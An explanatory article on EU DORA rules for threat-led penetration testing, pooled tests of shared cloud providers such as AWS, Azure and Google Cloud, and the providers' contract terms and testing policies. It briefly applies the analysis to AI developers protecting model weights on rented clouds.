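# Pooled threat-led testing of shared cloud providers, and how it could be applied to frontier AI models

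## Threat-led tests and shared cloud providers

A threat-led penetration test (TLPT) is an attack that an organisation orders against itself without telling the staff who defend its systems. Professional testers attack the live systems, imitating criminals or state hackers who are likely to target the organisation, according to current intelligence. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important banks and some other financial firms to undergo a TLPT at least every three years. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, DORA obliges financial firms to withstand, respond to and recover from any disruption of their information technology. It also gives European supervisors direct oversight of the technology suppliers most critical to the sector.

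Much of what an attacker would target in a bank is now on a public cloud, meaning computers that another company owns and rents to the public. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, describes a highly concentrated cloud market in which many providers rely on proprietary technology (ECB, 2025, guide to cloud outsourcing). Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the biggest providers, has more than a million customers. A bank's management body keeps ultimate responsibility for technology risk, however much the bank outsources. The bank therefore has to show that its critical functions would survive a serious attack, even though some of the targets belong to a provider that serves many other customers and doesn't let any one of them attack the shared parts.

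### More than a penetration test

An ordinary penetration tester looks for technical flaws and careless settings in one system, such as a web server. *Digital operational resilience testing*, by Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, lists penetration tests among the methods open to every financial firm under DORA. These firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Threat-led tests are for selected firms only. The FMA quotes DORA's definition of such a test as a "controlled, bespoke, intelligence-led (red team) test" of a firm's critical live systems. A red team is a group of testers who play the attacker.

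The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) (the "testing standards"). In the preamble, the Commission explains that penetration tests are not enough because they usually cover a single system in isolation and don't show how a targeted attack on the whole organisation, including its people and procedures, would go. For example, a penetration tester might report that a payroll server lacks a security update. A threat-led tester would send a payroll clerk a convincing email, use the clerk's account to reach that server, look for a way from there to the payment system, and see whether anybody notices.

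The work starts with about four weeks of intelligence gathering on the bank's exposed points and its probable attackers. The active attack then lasts at least 12 weeks. The Commission divides it into six stages:

- reconnaissance, in which the testers collect what they can about the target;
- weaponisation, the preparation of tools and plans for this particular target;
- delivery, the launch of the attack;
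- exploitation, in which they break into servers and networks and trick staff;
- control and movement, from the first compromised machine to more valuable ones;
- actions on target, in which they reach the data or system that they agreed on beforehand.

The agreed targets are called flags. A flag might be the ability to release a payment without authorisation. If the testers reach it, a real attack would have succeeded too. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets them move to the next stage, so that they don't spend the whole 12 weeks on one strong early defence.

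The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the handbook behind these tests, describes their purpose as finding strengths and weaknesses and learning from them. Banks do not pass or fail. At the end, an authority attests that the test met the requirements, but this does not certify that the bank is secure.

### The parties

A control team at the tested bank manages the exercise. The Commission wants this team to be as small as possible, with members senior enough to have access to the management board. Apart from the bank's management body, they are normally the only people in the bank who know about the test. The blue team is everyone else who defends the bank's systems, from the security operations centre to the helpdesk. The test is kept secret from them because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual, which would make the bank look better defended than it is.

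A threat intelligence provider, which must come from outside the bank, studies the bank and its likely attackers and develops the attack scenarios. The testers then plan and carry out attacks based on these scenarios. Some firms may use their own employees as testers, but the large banks under ECB supervision must hire outsiders. A public authority (the TLPT authority) oversees the test. For those large banks, it is the ECB. The authority assigns test managers, who follow every phase and approve the main documents and decisions. They can have the authority withhold its attestation if the bank does not carry out the test properly.

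Under the Commission's definitions, both the control team and the blue team can include staff of the bank's suppliers where the scope of the test makes them relevant. This matters for clouds because the people best placed to notice an intruder in the cloud's lower layers work for the cloud provider. A test that reached those layers would have to count them among the defenders and keep most of them unaware of it.

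These roles predate DORA. They come from TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), which the ECB and the EU's national central banks developed together and published in May 2018. The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* lists twenty countries as adopters, and authorities can apply the framework to any critical sector, not only finance. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that DORA and the testing standards lay down the "what" of a test, and TIBER-EU the "how". Only DORA and the standards are binding.

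### The layers of a cloud

A cloud's lowest layer consists of buildings, power, cables and servers. Virtualisation software runs on the servers and divides each one into several virtual machines that behave like separate computers. Each customer is a tenant, and the software keeps tenants apart, so a bank's virtual machine can share hardware with another customer's without either having access to the other's data. The ECB lists this sharing among the risks a bank should assess before signing a contract.

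The control plane is the layer least familiar to outsiders and probably the most important one here. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* takes the term from network routers, where the data plane moves the traffic and the control plane sets the rules by which it moves. In a cloud, a running virtual machine belongs to the data plane. When a customer asks for a new one, the control plane finds a physical server with room, connects the network, prepares a disk, issues credentials and adds the firewall rules. The control plane of the identity service also creates roles, attaches permissions to them and changes passwords, according to AWS's *Appendix A*. Used broadly, the term covers all the provider's own systems for identity, keys, scheduling and administration, which govern every tenant.

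An intruder with enough control over that layer could issue himself credentials for a bank's virtual machine without having to break into it. How many tenants he could reach would depend on how the provider has divided its control plane internally, and customers can see little of that. The ECB gives some idea of the power involved when it warns banks that a cloud provider has the technical ability to cut off any customer's service at any time, in a way that neither the bank nor another provider can reverse. AWS, writing about outages, says control planes are more complex than data planes and therefore statistically more likely to fail. That complexity can also make them harder to secure.

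Managed services are the next layer. Instead of renting a bare virtual machine and installing a database on it, a bank can rent the database, and the provider looks after the machine and the software underneath. The top layer is the customer's own configuration, which consists of its applications, data, firewall settings and access permissions.

### Who secures which layer

Cloud providers divide the security work with their customers along these layers. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, from the buildings up to the virtualisation layer, and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. A customer using a plain virtual machine must update the operating system, secure its applications and configure the firewall. With a managed storage service or database, AWS takes over the operating system and the platform, and the customer remains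 responsible for its data, encryption options and permissions. Microsoft divides the work in much the same way for its Azure cloud. Azure customers are always responsible for their data, endpoints (the devices that connect to the cloud), accounts and access management, whichever service they use.

This is a reasonable way to divide the work, and a provider with a large security staff may well do its part better than a bank would. But a customer that moves from virtual machines to managed services hands more layers to the provider and loses the right to attack them in a test. For the layers it runs, AWS refers customers to its documentation on controls and compliance. A bank can learn from these documents which controls exist, but not what would happen if a capable intruder tried to get past them.

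### A payment system on a public cloud

Suppose a bank runs its payment system on a public cloud. The payment application runs on virtual machines, a managed database records every payment, and roles determine which employees and programs may write to that database. The testers' flag is to insert a false payment.

| Layer | In the payment system | Who secures it | Can the bank test it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
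| Buildings and hardware | Data centres, servers, disks | Provider | No |
| Software separating tenants | The barrier between the bank's virtual machines and those of strangers | Provider | Hardly: some providers let testers try the barrier on certain services, but they must stop if they get through |
| Control plane | The systems that issue credentials and apply permissions | Provider | No |
| Managed services | The payment database | Provider runs it; bank sets permissions and encryption | Only the bank's own settings, and on some services nothing |
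| Customer's configuration | Payment application, operating system, firewall rules, staff accounts | Bank | Yes |

One route to the flag stays inside the bank's part of the cloud. The testers steal an engineer's password, find that the engineer's role has wider permissions than the job needs, and write to the database. The bank can test this route without harming anyone else's systems, and the big providers allow such work. AWS customers need no approval for a penetration test of resources in their own account. Microsoft stopped requiring prior approval for Azure tests in 2017. Google does not require notice, according to its *Cloud Security FAQ*, as long as the test affects only the customer's own projects. But AWS treats red-team exercises, which include threat-led tests, as a separate category, for which the customer must file a request describing the plan, its risks and the desired outcomes.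 Somebody at AWS therefore has to learn of a test that is supposed to be secret, even when it targets only the bank's own account.

The other route is through the provider. An attacker can deceive one of the provider's administrators, get into the control plane, and give himself a role that can write to the bank's database. Or he can rent a virtual machine like any other customer and break through the barrier between tenants. The bank is not allowed to test either attack. AWS forbids customers to assess its services themselves or any of its infrastructure outside their own accounts. Some managed services have stricter rules. AWS allows no customer penetration tests on Connect Customer, its contact-centre service, because of the risk of damage.

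Microsoft's published testing rules are detailed enough to compare with the six stages of a threat-led attack. Testers may set up their own trial tenants and look for ways from one into another. They may also try to break out of certain shared services. Once they find a vulnerability, they must report it and may not go beyond a first proof that it exists. They therefore can't move on to further systems, which is the fifth stage, or use credentials or read data that belong to others, which is mostly what the sixth consists of. They also may not trick Microsoft's employees, which excludes the human side of the fourth stage. The permitted work is close to an ordinary penetration test. Microsoft also reserves the right to interrupt any attack in progress, whether or not it is part of a valid test.

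It is hard to blame the providers for this. The Commission warns in the testing standards that a test on live systems can crash them, interrupt services, or destroy and expose data. A bank that tests its own systems has weighed and accepted this risk, but the other tenants of a shared cloud have not.

A bank can simulate part of an attack that comes through its cloud provider. With the authority's agreement, the control team could use a leg-up to give the testers an administrator's credentials for the bank's own account, as if an intruder had obtained them from the provider's control plane. The bank would learn whether its staff notice the intruder and how much damage the intruder can do, but not how hard it is to get such credentials from the provider or whether the provider's defenders would have caught the theft. The simulated attack may also be easier to detect than a real one, since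 a real intruder in the control plane might leave fewer traces in the logs that customers can read.

Learning the rest requires attacking the provider's own layers with the provider's consent. Under certain legal conditions, DORA allows this through a pooled test, a single TLPT in which several financial firms that use the same provider take part and the provider contracts the tester.

AI developers that train or serve their models on another company's cloud face the same problem as banks, but the asset at risk is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief would want the weights because anyone who copies them has the model. A developer's testers can simulate a theft from its own tenant, but like a bank's testers, they cannot test the route through the provider's control plane.

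## When a pooled test is allowed and which form of test to choose

DORA (the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022) allows pooled tests only as an exception. A bank can't choose one merely because it is cheaper, and can't impose one on a provider. The rules take up a few sentences of Article 26, and recital 60 explains their purpose. Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) reproduces both from Official Journal L 333 of 27 December 2022.

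### Outsourced systems and the bank's responsibility

Under Article 26(2), each TLPT must cover several or all of a firm's critical or important functions and run on the live systems behind them. The firm must identify all of those systems, including outsourced ones. It then decides which functions the test needs to cover, and the authority validates the choice. Recital 59 confirms that one test does not have to cover every function.

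A bank therefore has to list its outsourced systems, but it does not automatically have to attack them all. The European Commission requires the bank to state, in the scope document it submits for approval, whether each system is outsourced and to whom, so the bank can't leave one out of the test unnoticed. The ECB tells its banks to consider including a provider's infrastructure, processes and people, depending on how far these support the bank's systems or could harm them. A control plane that can issue credentials for the payment system seems an obvious candidate.

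Once a provider is in scope, Article 26(3) requires the bank to take the measures needed to ensure that the provider takes part. The bank also keeps full responsibility for complying with DORA. A provider's refusal does not relieve the bank of these duties, so the bank needs a contractual right to the provider's participation before any test begins.

### The grounds for pooling

Article 26(4) permits a pooled test if taking part in a TLPT is "reasonably expected" to harm the provider's customers outside DORA in one of two ways:

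- the quality or security of the services they receive would suffer;
- the confidentiality of the data related to those services would suffer.

The testers might overload part of the control plane on the public cloud that hosts the bank's payment system, so that a hospital can't start new virtual machines, which would affect the quality of a service. If they broke through the barrier between tenants and saw a retailer's customer records, they would breach confidentiality.

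The hospital and the retailer matter because DORA does not cover them. Harm to other EU banks doesn't count, even if the same outage hits them just as hard. A provider that serves only financial firms under DORA therefore can't meet either condition, however many of them share its systems. The legislators don't give a reason, but perhaps they thought financial firms, which have their own testing duties, could be expected to bear some of the risk, while a hospital could not.

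Because damage need only be "reasonably expected", nobody has to prove that it would occur, but a provider's general dislike of being attacked would hardly be enough. Article 26(4) doesn't specify who decides whether damage can be expected. In practice, the bank and the provider would have to convince the participating firms' TLPT authorities, because the Commission requires those authorities to assess together whether a pooled test is feasible and suitable under that article.

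Recital 60 confirms that pooling should be allowed "only where" one of the two kinds of harm is expected, and saving money is not among the grounds.

Pooling would most likely protect the hospital by reducing the number of attacks and by giving the provider its own contract with the tester, although the testers still attack live, shared systems. That contract can require the tester to protect other customers' data and to stop when something goes wrong. In an individual test, the tester's contract is with the bank, so the provider depends on the terms the bank negotiated.

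### Consent, direction and liability

The bank and the provider "may agree in writing" to a pooled test. Either can refuse, and Article 26 gives no authority the power to order one. The ECB may opt for a pooled test in exceptional cases, if the bank proposes it and the provider and the other necessary parties are willing.

Once the agreement is in place, the provider signs a contract with an external tester and can't use its own staff for the test. One designated financial firm directs the test. The firms' TLPT authorities agree on which firm, taking into account the services the provider delivers to each firm and the efficiency of the test. Under the Commission's rules, the provider has no vote in that decision.

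DORA sets no maximum number of participants, requiring only that the number suit the complexity and types of services involved. For any test with several parties, the ECB's TIBER-EU handbook recommends keeping the number down and including only organisations that rely on the same systems. Two banks with the same cloud provider may not qualify if one rents virtual machines in Frankfurt and the other uses a managed database in Dublin. They could still share the systems that issue their credentials.

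A pooled test must cover the relevant range of services that support the participants' critical functions. The Commission has added that at least one attack scenario must include the provider's own underlying systems. Without this requirement, five banks could pool a test of their own cloud settings without testing the layers they share.

The test then counts as a TLPT carried out by every participant, so each has met its duty to run one every three years. Unless the lead authority decides otherwise, each firm must still follow all the steps of a normal test, and each control team makes its own risk assessment. The designated firm's control team also assesses the risks of having several firms in one test.

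Under Article 26(7), the financial firms remain fully responsible for the impact of a pooled test. If a tester hired by the cloud provider brings down a payment system, the banks are responsible, even though none of them signed the tester's contract.

### A tester paid by the target

Targets commonly pay their testers. In an individual test, the bank that pays is also the main reader of the report, so a lenient test wastes its money. In a pooled test, the provider pays, but its customers and their supervisors will read the report. The provider would therefore have reason to prefer a lenient tester, and a tester who hopes for another contract would have reason to be lenient.

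Articles 24 and 27 of DORA only partly address this. Independent parties, internal or external, must carry out the tests. Testers for a TLPT must have a very good reputation, proven expertise and insurance against misconduct and negligence, and must either be certified or follow a formal code of conduct. But the explicit rules on conflicts of interest concern internal testers, and neither article prohibits an external tester from having other business with the company it tests.

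The Commission's testing standards are stricter, but mainly for those who supply the threat intelligence. While they work on a test, they may not perform defensive tasks for the bank or the cloud provider, or any other service that may create a conflict of interest. The rule for external testers is narrower and only bars them from working for a threat intelligence company that is performing defensive tasks for one of the parties at the same time. As written, it doesn't stop a tester from selling unrelated consulting to the cloud provider. The ECB's guide says banks should ensure by contract that testers don't have any conflict of interest, but the guide isn't binding and assumes that the bank signs the contract.

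The better protection is that the control team and the authority oversee the work. Article 26(4) moves only the tester's contract to the provider. Under the Commission's definition, the threat intelligence company still contracts with the financial firm, so the cloud provider does not pay the people who propose the scenarios. The control team and the authority approve the attack plan. The testers report to both at least once a week during the attack and give their report to the control team afterwards. The authority can also object to a tester before the contract is signed. The Commission wrote this rule for contracts that a bank's control team signs, so in a pooled test the designated firm would presumably have to get the authority's opinion before the provider signs.

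These rules would make it hard for a provider to suppress a serious finding. A lack of effort is much harder to detect. For example, the testers might find a promising way into the control plane and drop it after two days. The designated firm needs people on its control team who know enough about clouds to ask why. The written agreement could also let that firm choose the tester, and could fix the fee in advance regardless of what the testers find. The law requires neither, but without them "independent" mostly means that the testers are not the provider's employees.

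### Four forms of test

There are two ways to test a provider besides individual and pooled tests. A joint test is for financial firms that share systems within a group or use the same technology company belonging to the group. A provider can also commission its own test without involving any customer.

| Form | Who contracts the tester | Who directs | What the testers can reach | Who gets the findings |
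|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual test with the provider in scope | The bank | The bank's control team, which may include provider staff | The bank's functions, and the provider's systems behind them as far as the provider allows | The bank, the defenders and the authority |
| Pooled test | The provider | The designated firm | The participants' functions and, in at least one scenario, the provider's underlying systems | The participants, the defenders and the authorities |
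| Joint test | Normally the firm chosen to conduct the test | That firm | The group's functions and shared systems, including those of its technology company | The group's firms, the defenders and the authorities |
| Test commissioned by the provider | The provider | The provider | Whatever the provider chooses | The provider, which decides what to tell customers |

A test that the provider commissions may well go deepest, because the provider knows its own weak points and can order an attack on its control plane without negotiating with a group of banks. But customers have no say in the scope and can't tell whether the testers avoided the difficult parts. Such a test also doesn't satisfy a bank's duty under DORA, which begins with a notification from the authority to the financial firm. Service providers can undergo TIBER-EU tests, and an authority's involvement would make the result more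 credible, but the provider's test still wouldn't replace the bank's. The ECB doesn't count even a bank's own voluntary TIBER test towards DORA.

Sharing findings from a pooled test is delicate because the participants may be competitors. A report describing how the testers entered one bank's account would be useful to the provider but would embarrass that bank if another bank read it. The ECB's handbook lets the parties decide whether to submit documents separately or together. It would be sensible to share findings about the provider and keep each bank's own weaknesses in a separate report.

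### A decision procedure

A bank can narrow down the choice in five steps. The steps put the legal conditions in a practical order, which DORA doesn't prescribe.

1. Choose the critical functions to test and list the systems behind them. If no other company's systems matter for a realistic attack, use an individual test of the bank's own systems.
2. If the important systems are shared within a group, or belong to a technology company that serves the group, ask the authority about a joint test. Use individual tests if a joint one would be less thorough.
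3. If they belong to an outside provider, ask whether it can take part in an individual test without likely harm to customers outside DORA. If it can, include it in that test.
4. If such harm is likely, find out whether other financial firms rely on the same systems, whether the provider will agree in writing, and whether the authorities consider pooling suitable. If all three answers are yes, use a pooled test.
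5. Otherwise, test the bank's own part of the service and simulate a break-in at the provider with a leg-up. Ask the provider for the results of its own tests, and record the untested route as a remaining risk.

The last step is a fallback, and the bank should discuss it with the authority early. Under Article 26(3), the bank remains responsible even if a provider does not cooperate.

**A bank on a hyperscale cloud.** The bank's payment system runs on a very large public cloud, such as AWS, and depends on the provider's control plane. So do the systems of hospitals, shops and public offices. A test attack that went far enough to be useful could plausibly harm these other customers, so the legal condition for pooling is easy to meet. The main obstacle is getting the provider's consent. The bank also needs other financial firms as partners, and if some are in other EU countries, the bank's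 authority contacts theirs. A pooled test that concentrates on credentials and administration would suit this case best. If the provider refuses, the bank has to use the fallback in step 5.

Suppose a small company runs trading software for five banks on a shared database. If the banks are its only customers, Article 26(4) does not permit a pooled test, because there is no customer outside DORA whom a test could harm. Each bank has to include the company in an individual test, even though a small group relying on the same systems seems ideal for pooling and the company's staff will face much the same attack five times. If the company also serves energy traders on the same database, a pooled test may be allowed, because an attack could expose their data. But it may not be if the energy traders have a separate installation that the testers can avoid.

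The ECB's definition of an intra-group provider includes a company that mainly serves banks in the same institutional protection scheme, in which banks (often savings or cooperative banks) support each other if one gets into difficulty. If the software company belongs to a financial group and the five banks belong to the same scheme, they could also ask for a joint test, which does not depend on harm to outsiders.

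For **a banking group with its own data centre company**, a joint test is the natural choice. The Commission tells authorities to prefer a joint test to individual ones where it may save money and staff, provided the test remains sound and effective. For large banks, the ECB looks at how similar the infrastructure is, how far the critical functions overlap and whether the test is feasible. A subsidiary that kept its old systems after the group bought it might therefore need its own test. At least one scenario must include the data centre company's systems. If that company has a red team, its members count as internal testers, so large banks under ECB supervision can't use them for the test.

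### What pooling saves and what it costs

If the five banks each ran a separate test of the minimum 12 weeks, with the trading-software company in scope throughout, the company would face 60 weeks of attack (5 × 12) in a three-year cycle. Unless the tests overlapped, that would be more than a third of the time. One pooled test of 12 weeks would reduce the total by 80%.

The real saving would probably be smaller. The Commission requires the attack's length to be proportionate to the number and complexity of the firms and providers involved, so an attack covering five banks should probably last longer than the 12-week minimum. If it lasted 20 weeks, pooling would still save 40 weeks of attack.

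A pooled test gives the testers less time on each bank's own systems. Suppose they spend four of the 12 weeks on the provider's shared systems and divide the rest equally among five banks. Each bank gets eight working days, compared with up to 12 weeks in a test of its own. That is very little time to deceive an employee, move through the network undetected and reach the payment system. A larger team could attack several banks at once, but this would raise the cost and the risk of detection. A pooled test could also have far fewer scenarios than the 15 or more in five individual tests if the lead authority relaxes the rule that every firm follows every step.

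The banks also lose the variety of five teams of testers. If the single team in a pooled test overlooks a weakness that another team would have found, all five banks miss it.

For the shared layers, though, 60 weeks of separate tests may reveal less than 12 weeks of pooled testing. A provider worried about its other customers is unlikely to let five different teams into its control plane, so all five would probably stop at the same barrier, and each bank would pay to discover it. Pooling is therefore worth the loss of depth when the banks most need to understand the route through the provider. If a bank's main weakness is more likely to be its own permissions and staff, an individual test is the better use of its 12 weeks. A bank that joins a pool should consider ordering an additional test of its own account, because its next compulsory TLPT may be three years away.

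## Getting the cloud provider's agreement

Whichever form of test a bank chooses, its testers need the provider's agreement to enter the provider's layers. DORA requires banks to get this agreement by contract, rather than ordering cloud providers to give it. Under Article 30(3)(d), a contract for technology services that support a critical or important function must oblige the provider to "participate and fully cooperate" in the bank's TLPT. A bank that signs without this clause is itself in breach of DORA, and has no promise to enforce when it wants to test.

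Article 30 doesn't specify which of the provider's systems the testers may attack, how often, who pays, or how much the bank may learn. The more natural reading is that a certificate can sometimes replace an inspection of a data centre but can't replace a TLPT. A provider might argue that certificates are enough, because Article 30(3)(e)(ii) allows "alternative assurance levels" where other clients' rights are affected. But that option is part of the bank's right to monitor and audit the provider, and the duty to join a TLPT is a separate item without any such exception.

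For tests that would endanger other customers, DORA allows a pooled test, which needs the provider's written agreement. Under the two articles, a provider that owes a bank full cooperation can apparently still refuse the one form of test that legislators designed for shared clouds. A bank can avoid this problem by getting the provider's consent to pooling in the main contract, long before anyone plans a test.

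### What AWS, Microsoft and Google promise

When it updated its contracts for DORA, Google Cloud announced that from 2025 it would take part in TLPTs by "facilitating pooled testing by an external tester". Google Cloud's *EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* repeats the commitment. The commitment is useful to a bank because it amounts to consent in principle, but it is narrower than the duty in Article 30(3)(d) because it doesn't cover a bank that has to test this year and can't find partners. That bank would also need Google to promise to join an individual test.

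Microsoft spreads its terms over several documents, including a DORA Addendum, a separate agreement for financial customers, and its general product, security and data protection terms. The reseller CDW attached the financial services terms to its *Digital Operational Resilience Act (“DORA”) Variation* (2025). Under these terms, customers may run penetration tests on their own deployments if they follow Microsoft's current testing policies. Microsoft also commissions outside penetration tests at least once a year and gives customers the results, including evidence that it keeps tenants' data apart.

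Neither test is a TLPT, because the customer's test covers only its own deployments and the annual test is Microsoft's, with no bank directing it. The DORA Addendum supplements these terms, so a bank's lawyers should look there for the duty to cooperate in a TLPT and check whether the addendum overrides the reference to Microsoft's current policies. Those policies forbid most of what a threat-led tester would do after getting into Microsoft's own systems.

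AWS refers customers who want to discuss DORA to their account teams. In a summary of its response to the consultation on the draft testing standards, AWS (2024) favours pooled tests for cloud providers because they avoid duplicated work and reduce the risk to customers. It also offers to help customers choose realistic attack scenarios. But this policy statement doesn't bind AWS to any particular customer, so the bank has to get any promise written into its own agreement.

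### What a customer may test without a special agreement

If the contract adds nothing, the provider's ordinary testing rules apply. AWS, Microsoft and Google draw the lines in different places.

| Layer | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's configuration | Penetration tests on listed services without approval; red-team exercises, simulated phishing and malware tests only on request | Penetration tests and red-team exercises without approval, within the published rules | Penetration tests without notice |
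| Managed services | The customer's own resources on listed services without approval; the services themselves forbidden | The customer's own web applications and similar resources without approval | The customer's own projects only |
| Software separating tenants | Forbidden | Attempts to cross between the customer's own trial tenants or to break out of some shared services; going further after a success forbidden | Forbidden if it affects other customers |
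| Control plane | Forbidden | First proof of a flaw only; using the flaw to go further forbidden | No permission beyond the customer's own projects |

None of these rules gives customers permission to attack the buildings and hardware underneath.

AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* confirms that customers can test only listed services without approval, and a bank's architects may choose a service that isn't on the list. According to SK C&C's *Requirements for Conducting Performance Testing within AWS*, the list includes AWS's virtual machines, load balancers and several managed databases. Customers must request stress tests that exceed AWS's limits at least 14 business days in advance.

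Attacks that flood a system with traffic have their own rules. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* permits a simulated flood if an AWS partner company carries it out. Microsoft prohibits customers from running such attacks and refers them to four approved simulation companies.

Microsoft's rules would hamper a threat-led test even inside the bank's own account. Testers may not use somebody else's credentials, even ones that have already leaked publicly, although a criminal would probably try those first. Azure's automatic abuse detection also sometimes flags legitimate tests, and Microsoft then expects the customer to reply with its authorisation and a description of the work. In a covert test, somebody on the control team has to receive that notice so that it doesn't alert the defenders. If a customer breaks the rules, Microsoft may suspend its account, which might shut down a bank's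 payment system.

The same rules list model weights among the data that testers may not extract without permission. An AI developer on Azure would therefore need Microsoft's agreement before its testers could try to steal weights through Microsoft's systems, just as a bank needs it before its testers try to steal payment records.

### What the industry asked for

Much of the evidence for the providers' resistance dates from March 2024, when the European supervisory authorities were consulting on draft testing standards. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for the digital industry, submitted a lobbying paper on the draft, as did the American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU), with its *Second batch of policy products under the Digital Operational Resilience Act* (2024). These papers and the contract terms above show what providers would like to avoid, but none of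 them records a case of AWS, Microsoft or Google refusing a particular bank's TLPT.

Some passages amount to an outright refusal of certain attacks. AmCham EU wrote that cloud providers "cannot" give a bank's testers privileged access to internal infrastructure that serves many customers. It wanted TLPTs to cover only security within the cloud, not security "of" the cloud, the same distinction AWS uses to divide security work between itself and its customers. DIGITALEUROPE argued that a bank can test only what it has built on the cloud, and considered the draft's method altogether unsuitable for clouds.

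Both associations also wanted to wait. AmCham EU welcomed pooled tests "in theory" but recommended that authorities not consider them until there was comprehensive TIBER-EU guidance. DIGITALEUROPE was even less consistent. It opposed explicit rules on pooling in the standards, but on the next page asked for a rule requiring banks and authorities to consider pooling whenever a provider is in scope. Perhaps its response combined the wishes of members with different interests. The case for waiting is weaker now because the ECB's 2025 handbook covers tests with several parties, although it leaves many practical questions for them to settle.

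Most of the demands are conditions under which a provider would take part. The associations wanted providers to be told about any test that affects them and to be able to join the control team. AmCham EU proposed suspending a test that endangers the provider's services and considering a pooled test instead. It also asked for a threshold to exempt minor suppliers, since many lack the staff to take part. DIGITALEUROPE asked for a say in the scope and timetable and for the attack to last four weeks instead of 12. AWS wanted more involvement for providers and tight limits on who sees the findings.

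DIGITALEUROPE also proposed, as substitutes, that providers reuse evidence from tests by recognised independent assessors and that banks attack test copies of critical systems. It said reusing evidence would lower costs, reduce the time spent on audits and make reports more consistent. These are sensible reasons for handling compliance this way, but none of them concerns whether an intruder could get in.

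The final standards do not meet the main demands. They keep the 12-week minimum and the testing on live systems, and they require every pooled test to include the provider's underlying systems. Providers can sit on the control team but have no automatic right to.

Some evidence also points to difficult contract negotiations, though it concerns DORA contracts and cloud contracts in general. In *Dora flood pitches banks against vendors*, the lawyer James Mulligan calls the revision of contracts between financial firms and their suppliers "very challenging". The banks caused part of the trouble by asking for late changes, some unrelated to resilience. WatersTechnology's *New regulation forces UK banks to scrutinize cloud* reports that British firms found it a heavy burden to change service terms with AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, or to get information from them.

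### Harm to other customers

Nobody seriously disputes that an attack on shared systems can harm outsiders. AmCham EU notes that those outsiders could include public bodies, even the European supervisory authorities. It worries most about leg-ups, because giving testers privileged access to a provider's internal systems could affect everyone who depends on those systems. DIGITALEUROPE doubts that any precaution can remove the risk on live systems, so it prefers testing on copies.

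A copy can show whether a technical attack works, but not whether anyone would catch the intruder, because it lacks the provider's real administrators, forgotten accounts and crowded alarm queues. A better solution is to narrow the live test. The provider can put the flags in dummy tenants, so that testers can prove they crossed the barrier without entering a hospital's machines. Testers can practise the riskiest steps on a copy first.

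AmCham EU's objection to leg-ups, which give a bank's testers privileged access, is also much weaker for a pooled test, because the provider hires the testers and can vet them and supervise their access. Microsoft's public rules show that at least one large provider tolerates careful attempts to break out of a shared service. Even an attack on a dummy tenant could crash a control plane that real tenants share, so the provider needs the right to stop the test.

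### Confidentiality

A provider has confidentiality obligations to all its customers, and AmCham EU argues that letting testers into shared infrastructure could breach them. The usual reply is that testers can prove they could read another customer's records without actually reading them. They can stop once they have gained the access permissions, or copy a file that the provider planted for the test.

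The provider is still right to want more protection than DORA guarantees. Under Article 27(3), contracts with external testers must ensure that the handling of test data does not create risks "to the financial entity". The article doesn't mention the cloud provider's other customers. In a pooled test, the provider can itself extend the tester's contract to protect them.

AmCham EU also objects that the duty to cooperate gives banks "carte blanche", because nobody knows the attack scenarios when the parties sign. It describes a loop in which the authority changes the scope, the bank renegotiates with the provider, the testers object, and everyone returns to the authority. It seems this could happen with a one-sentence clause. The parties can shorten the loop by agreeing in advance on the types of system that testers may attack, and attaching the scenarios to a separate agreement for each test.

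### Too many tests

AmCham EU considers one TLPT a year the practical maximum, and says a provider with hundreds of financial customers could be under test almost permanently. But far fewer customers have to run these tests than use the cloud. *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary by Eurofi, a think tank on financial regulation, reports that an official at a March 2026 seminar said around 80 banking groups had already been told they must run them.

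Suppose all 80 groups used the same cloud and put it in scope, which surely overstates the load from these groups. If each tested once every three years, the provider would face about 27 tests a year (80 / 3). At 12 weeks each, about six would be running at any time (27 × 12 / 52). So the objection is a good one even without thousands of testers.

Pools of five would reduce the total to 16 tests in three years, or about five a year. Getting down to one a year would take pools of about 27 banking groups, but the ECB advises keeping the number of participants low, and banks have their own objections to pooling. A cap of one test a year is therefore probably too low for the largest clouds. Some cap is reasonable, as long as every bank gets a place in a test before its three years run out.

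Smaller suppliers deserve more sympathy. A software company with 50 employees can't spare several of them for every customer's test, and it may not qualify for a pooled test if it serves only financial firms.

### Findings that help attackers

A report that explains how to get from one tenant to the control plane would be very valuable to a criminal. In a pooled test, several banks and authorities would have reasons to read it. AmCham EU wanted to restrict access to the full results and suggested a secure repository, but admitted that the repository would be a security problem too. AWS asked that authorities share information about vulnerabilities only with those who need it. Discussing oversight under DORA more broadly, AWS executive Mark Jopling told Eurofi (2025) that sensitive information can open new ways to attack all of a provider's customers, and he proposed secure exchange tools.

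The providers are mostly right about this, but it is a reason to distribute the findings carefully rather than to run fewer tests, because the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone writes them down. A participating bank usually needs to know which services a weakness affects, how serious it is, whether the provider detected the attack, and when the repair will be ready. It seldom needs the exact commands used in the attack. The authorities and a few people at the designated firm could read the full report on the provider's premises.

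AmCham EU and DIGITALEUROPE both asked that testers report any vulnerability in a provider's service to the provider immediately, because other customers may be exposed to it. Immediate reporting is good practice in ordinary security research, but in a covert test it could alert the defenders in the first week. The testers should instead tell the provider's people on the control team, who can order an urgent repair if customers are in danger.

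The associations' reason also helps the banks. If not knowing about a weakness may leave customers exposed, the provider should warn them when it can't fix the weakness quickly.

### The provider's own testers

Providers know their systems better than any outsider, and they can test all year. DIGITALEUROPE comes close to making this argument when it assigns platform testing to the provider under the usual division of responsibilities. Microsoft's contract follows the same logic and includes annual outside tests. AWS does not let customers test its contact-centre service and points to its own testing routine.

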